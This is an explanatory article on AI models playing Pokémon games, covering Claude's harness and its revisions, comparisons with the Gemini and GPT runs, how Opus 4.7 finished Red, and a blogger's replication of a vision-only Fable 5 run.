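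Hershey didn't explain why an old band-aid does harm, but it could keep a better model from doing something useful. For example, a developer might tell a model that keeps searching the same houses not to enter a building twice. A better model that obeys this rule might not go back for an item it needs. Hershey gave no measurements, so the improvement is his impression from watching the games.

### What the system prompt contains

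The system prompt never appeared on the stream, according to the blog post *Claude plays Pokemon*. Anthropic described it as mostly tips on using the tools, plus a few short reminders, such as one not to trust remembered knowledge.

Viewers noticed a mistake that shows why Hershey might want this reminder. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, so it sometimes decided it could avoid Mt. Moon by following Route 4. But the cave lies between the two halves of the route.

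The blog post also prints Claude's guess at the complete system prompt. The guess is about 260 words long, perhaps a third of the length that Summify reports for the real one. It omits the warning about queued button presses and the rival's name, both of which Hershey has said he put in the prompt. It does start with the advice not to rely on remembered knowledge, and it lists the right three tools, but it is poor evidence for anything more specific.

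### Is the Navigator the only simplification?

Hershey's remark that the Navigator is the only simplification is true if he meant that it is the only tool that plays part of the game for Claude. But the overlay and the game-state readout give Claude information it would otherwise have to work out from the picture.

Most of the readout only saves Claude a trip through the menus, but the game never shows the coordinates to anyone.

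The overlay helps more, and in Rock Tunnel it removes an obstacle from the game. It marks the walkable squares even in the dark, so Claude can cross the cave without Flash. Claude Opus 4.7 went to get Flash anyway, which took time and made the tunnel no easier. If the overlay already worked this way in spring 2025, Opus 4 didn't need to spend a day earning Flash either.

By late 2025, the harness also put small text labels on people and on items on the ground. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* had already described the early version as "a great deal of scaffolding", while Hershey called it "pretty simple". Both descriptions are fair. The harness has only three tools and a short prompt, but much of it compensates for Claude's poor vision.

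### What Hershey added and removed

A public document records how the harness changed from model to model. Levine, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, quotes its entry for Opus 4.5. People who followed the stream have described other changes, but they don't give exact dates for all of the removals.

| When | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| For Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Navigator support for crossing water with Surf and for side entrances to gates; special handling of spin and teleport squares | Some tailored prompts |
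| At some point before the Opus 4.7 run | | The critic; hints for understanding the picture; general advice; limits on memory files |
| For Opus 4.7 (spring 2026) | A zoom tool; a store of screenshots | Limits on button sequences |

Some of the changes for Opus 4.5 repaired the harness. Spin squares are floor arrows that send the character sliding until something stops him, and the Navigator could walk him onto one by accident. Claude had no way to tell when this happened. Hershey marked spin and teleport squares as not walkable and made the harness wait for the character to stop before taking the next screenshot. He also added Surf, because no earlier Claude had got far enough to use it.

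Hershey's repairs matter when comparing models, because some of Opus 4.5's progress in the Team Rocket Hideout is due to them. The hideout, a gang's underground base, is full of the spin squares and was one of the two places where earlier models had been stuck for months. Viewers thought the changes made it easier, though far from trivial.

For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool that enlarges part of the screen. The enlarged picture contains no new information, but models often notice details in it that they would otherwise miss. Another new tool saves screenshots, or pieces of them, for Claude to look at later. He also let Claude press more buttons in one action, including A several times in a row in dialogue and menus. He had limited this in an earlier version to prevent mistakes.

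The harness's instructions became simpler while its tools became more capable. The button limit, which protected weaker models, slowed down a stronger one. Removing it fits Hershey's practice of deleting workarounds, but it also gives the new model an ability its predecessor lacked.

### How much help did Gemini and GPT have?

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red, in May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red. Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran the Gemini stream and built its harness after seeing Claude's. In April 2025, Julian Bradshaw wrote in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* that Gemini had got nearly twice as far in about 68,000 actions as Claude had in about 215,000.

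Gemini's screenshots had more detailed text labels, and it also received a map of its surroundings as text. This was a large advantage because neither model was good at reading the screen. Gemini could also consult a second copy of itself that worked out routes by following a set search method in its reasoning. Joel Z added this helper midway through the run, and Gemini used it to solve a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout.

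Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better pathfinding tool, since the Navigator carries out any valid request. One reader disagreed because the Navigator stops at the edge of the screen, while Gemini's helper could plan a route halfway across a map if Gemini had already explored the squares. The reader's argument is stronger in places like Mt. Moon, where the difficulty is choosing a direction.

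OpenAI's GPT-5.1 later finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complex game. The model had a map that filled in as it explored, and it was prompted to explore almost everything first. It could also use a navigator with its own reasoning and place markers on the map. Similar map labels in *Research Notes* helped Claude only marginally, though it did stop forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center.

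| Model | Game | Steps | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | 106,505 | 813 | Finished |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 | 108 | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | Red | 48,854 | over 300 | Still playing |

This table isn't a fair ranking of the models, because they played different games with different information and their steps were not the same size. GPT-5.1 took about 41 seconds per step, Gemini about 27 and Claude about 22. A navigator that crosses half a map in one step lowers the step count without making the model any better at playing.

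Joel Z also changed Gemini's harness during the run and occasionally gave it hints. He said that his stream did not show that Gemini was better than Claude.

Chance makes single runs unreliable too. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed, and Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied enormously between attempts. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full games and perhaps a year, and by then there would be new models.

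The closest thing to a fair test was a friend's experiment, which ran all three companies' models on the same basic harness. The friend's early opinion was that Gemini was a little better at identifying objects and clearly better at making maps, while Claude gave up on hopeless goals sooner.

Joel Z has since removed much of Gemini's help. In early 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue without the text map, the ready-made helpers or the data on walkable squares. It could still write its own Python programs to find routes, which Claude could not do.

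### From Opus 4.5 to the first win

The four models that followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the stream reached the same point in the story faster, but got no further. Opus 4.5 was the first model to get past that point.

A tree that the player has to cut down blocks the way into the gym of Erika, the fourth Gym Leader. Opus 4.5 circled the building for about four days, or 8,000 steps, and tried to cut through the roof. It eventually left to do the Team Rocket Hideout instead. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

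Claude then took just over 50,000 steps to get through Silph Co., a large office building. It needed a key that was lying on the ground, but it had decided that items on the ground were worthless. It checked the floors repeatedly for weeks, and when it noticed the key, it often dismissed it as an unimportant person. The harness's text label did not help much, because Claude ignored what the label was attached to. One day Claude picked up the key for no obvious reason.

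After its 112,000 steps in the Pokémon Mansion, Opus 4.5 earned all eight badges and reached Victory Road. There, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches, each shown as a round mark on a single square. Opus 4.5 didn't recognise the switches. It was still in Victory Road at 230,000 steps, and Hershey restarted the game when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, a large improvement. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every square it could reach. This method takes longer in the later puzzles because they have more squares to try, and Opus 4.6 stayed in the cave for months.

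Opus 4.7 finally got through, although it took nearly a day to solve one puzzle after noting where the switch was. It then lost a close battle against the champion. Before trying again, it bought items to heal and revive its Pokémon, and it won in May 2026.

### What made the difference?

Better vision is the obvious explanation. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.7 had "substantially better vision" and could accept images at a higher resolution. The higher resolution alone probably did little for a picture of 160 by 144 pixels, but the model did recognise the switches without the zoom tool.

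Some viewers thought that Opus 4.6 had seen the switches as well. It sometimes wrote that one square looked different, then dismissed it as an item or a floor decoration. If these viewers are right, Opus 4.6 failed mainly in its reasoning, because a player looking for a place to put a boulder should try the odd-looking square first. Poor vision and poor reasoning are hard to separate here, since a model that sees a mark more clearly also has more reason to take it seriously.

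The new tools helped in smaller ways. Opus 4.7 used the zoom to read the arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout. In Cerulean City, it walked past the Pokémon Center because of its blue roof, then recognised its mistake from a saved screenshot. Longer button sequences let it run away from wild Pokémon in fewer actions, so battles took up less of the context window during a boulder puzzle. Longer sequences also lower the step count, though Opus 4.7 may well have needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to cover the same ground.

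Opus 4.7 was also lucky. When earlier Claudes became confused, they often used Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave, which resets the boulder puzzles. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, none of its Pokémon could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make space. One viewer doubted that this decided the run, since Opus 4.7 had good notes on the puzzles and solved several of them again when it had to. Dig would probably have slowed it down but not stopped it from finishing the game.

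Memorized knowledge of Pokémon made the whole game easier, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 succeeded where Opus 4.6 failed. Both models could recall the plot and roughly where to find important items, but neither seemed able to recall the solutions to individual puzzles. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 on the game, though some people have wondered whether it did.

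The most likely cause is better vision, perhaps with better judgement about what the model saw. Running an older model on the new harness would help test this, but nobody has published such a run. Opus 4.6 might have done better with saved screenshots and longer button sequences, or the longer sequences might have led it to make more mistakes.

### Fable 5 plays from screenshots alone

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5, had finished Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". FireRed is a 2004 remake of Red with more detailed graphics. Fable 5 received raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with such help. Anthropic did not say who built this harness, and it published no code, step count or cost.

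The blogger qingze then tried to reproduce the result. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a harness of about 800 lines that gives Fable 5 one screenshot and its own notes at each turn. Fable 5 can press buttons and rewrite the notes, and it summarizes the conversation every 20 turns. Of the nine open-source harnesses qingze had examined, only one other showed the model the game through screenshots alone. Hershey's starter code also gave the model the text of the game's dialogue, read from the game's memory.

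Fable 5 won its first badge in 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The run supports Anthropic's claim about the harness, but it stopped at 2,000 turns and so covers only the beginning of the game. It used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, which probably made the text harder to read.

Fable 5's reasoning showed that it knew what was coming in the game. At turn 78, it wrote in its notes that it should collect Oak's Parcel, an item the game did not give it until turn 219. It also knew which Pokémon its rival was about to choose. Like Hershey, qingze had told the model not to rely on remembered knowledge. The instruction did not stop Fable 5 from remembering the game, but when its memory conflicted with the screen, it went with the screen.

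The same model did much worse in a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which it seemed to remember only in outline. It failed to cross one early route in 763 turns and three attempts. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze chose a harder test, a fan-made game from January 2026 for which Fable 5 had probably never read a guide. In 2,000 turns, the model covered what a person would play in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in FireRed. It described itself as blocked 905 times, compared with 264 in FireRed, and lost track of a Pokémon Center it had walked past.

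Fable 5 updated its notes about as often in both games, so it had not become careless about note-taking. Missing knowledge could plausibly explain the slower progress, but the fan-made game also has a harder opening maze, and qingze ran each game only once at full length. To separate the two causes, qingze plans to have Fable 5 play FireRed with a rearranged map, where remembered routes would lead it the wrong way.
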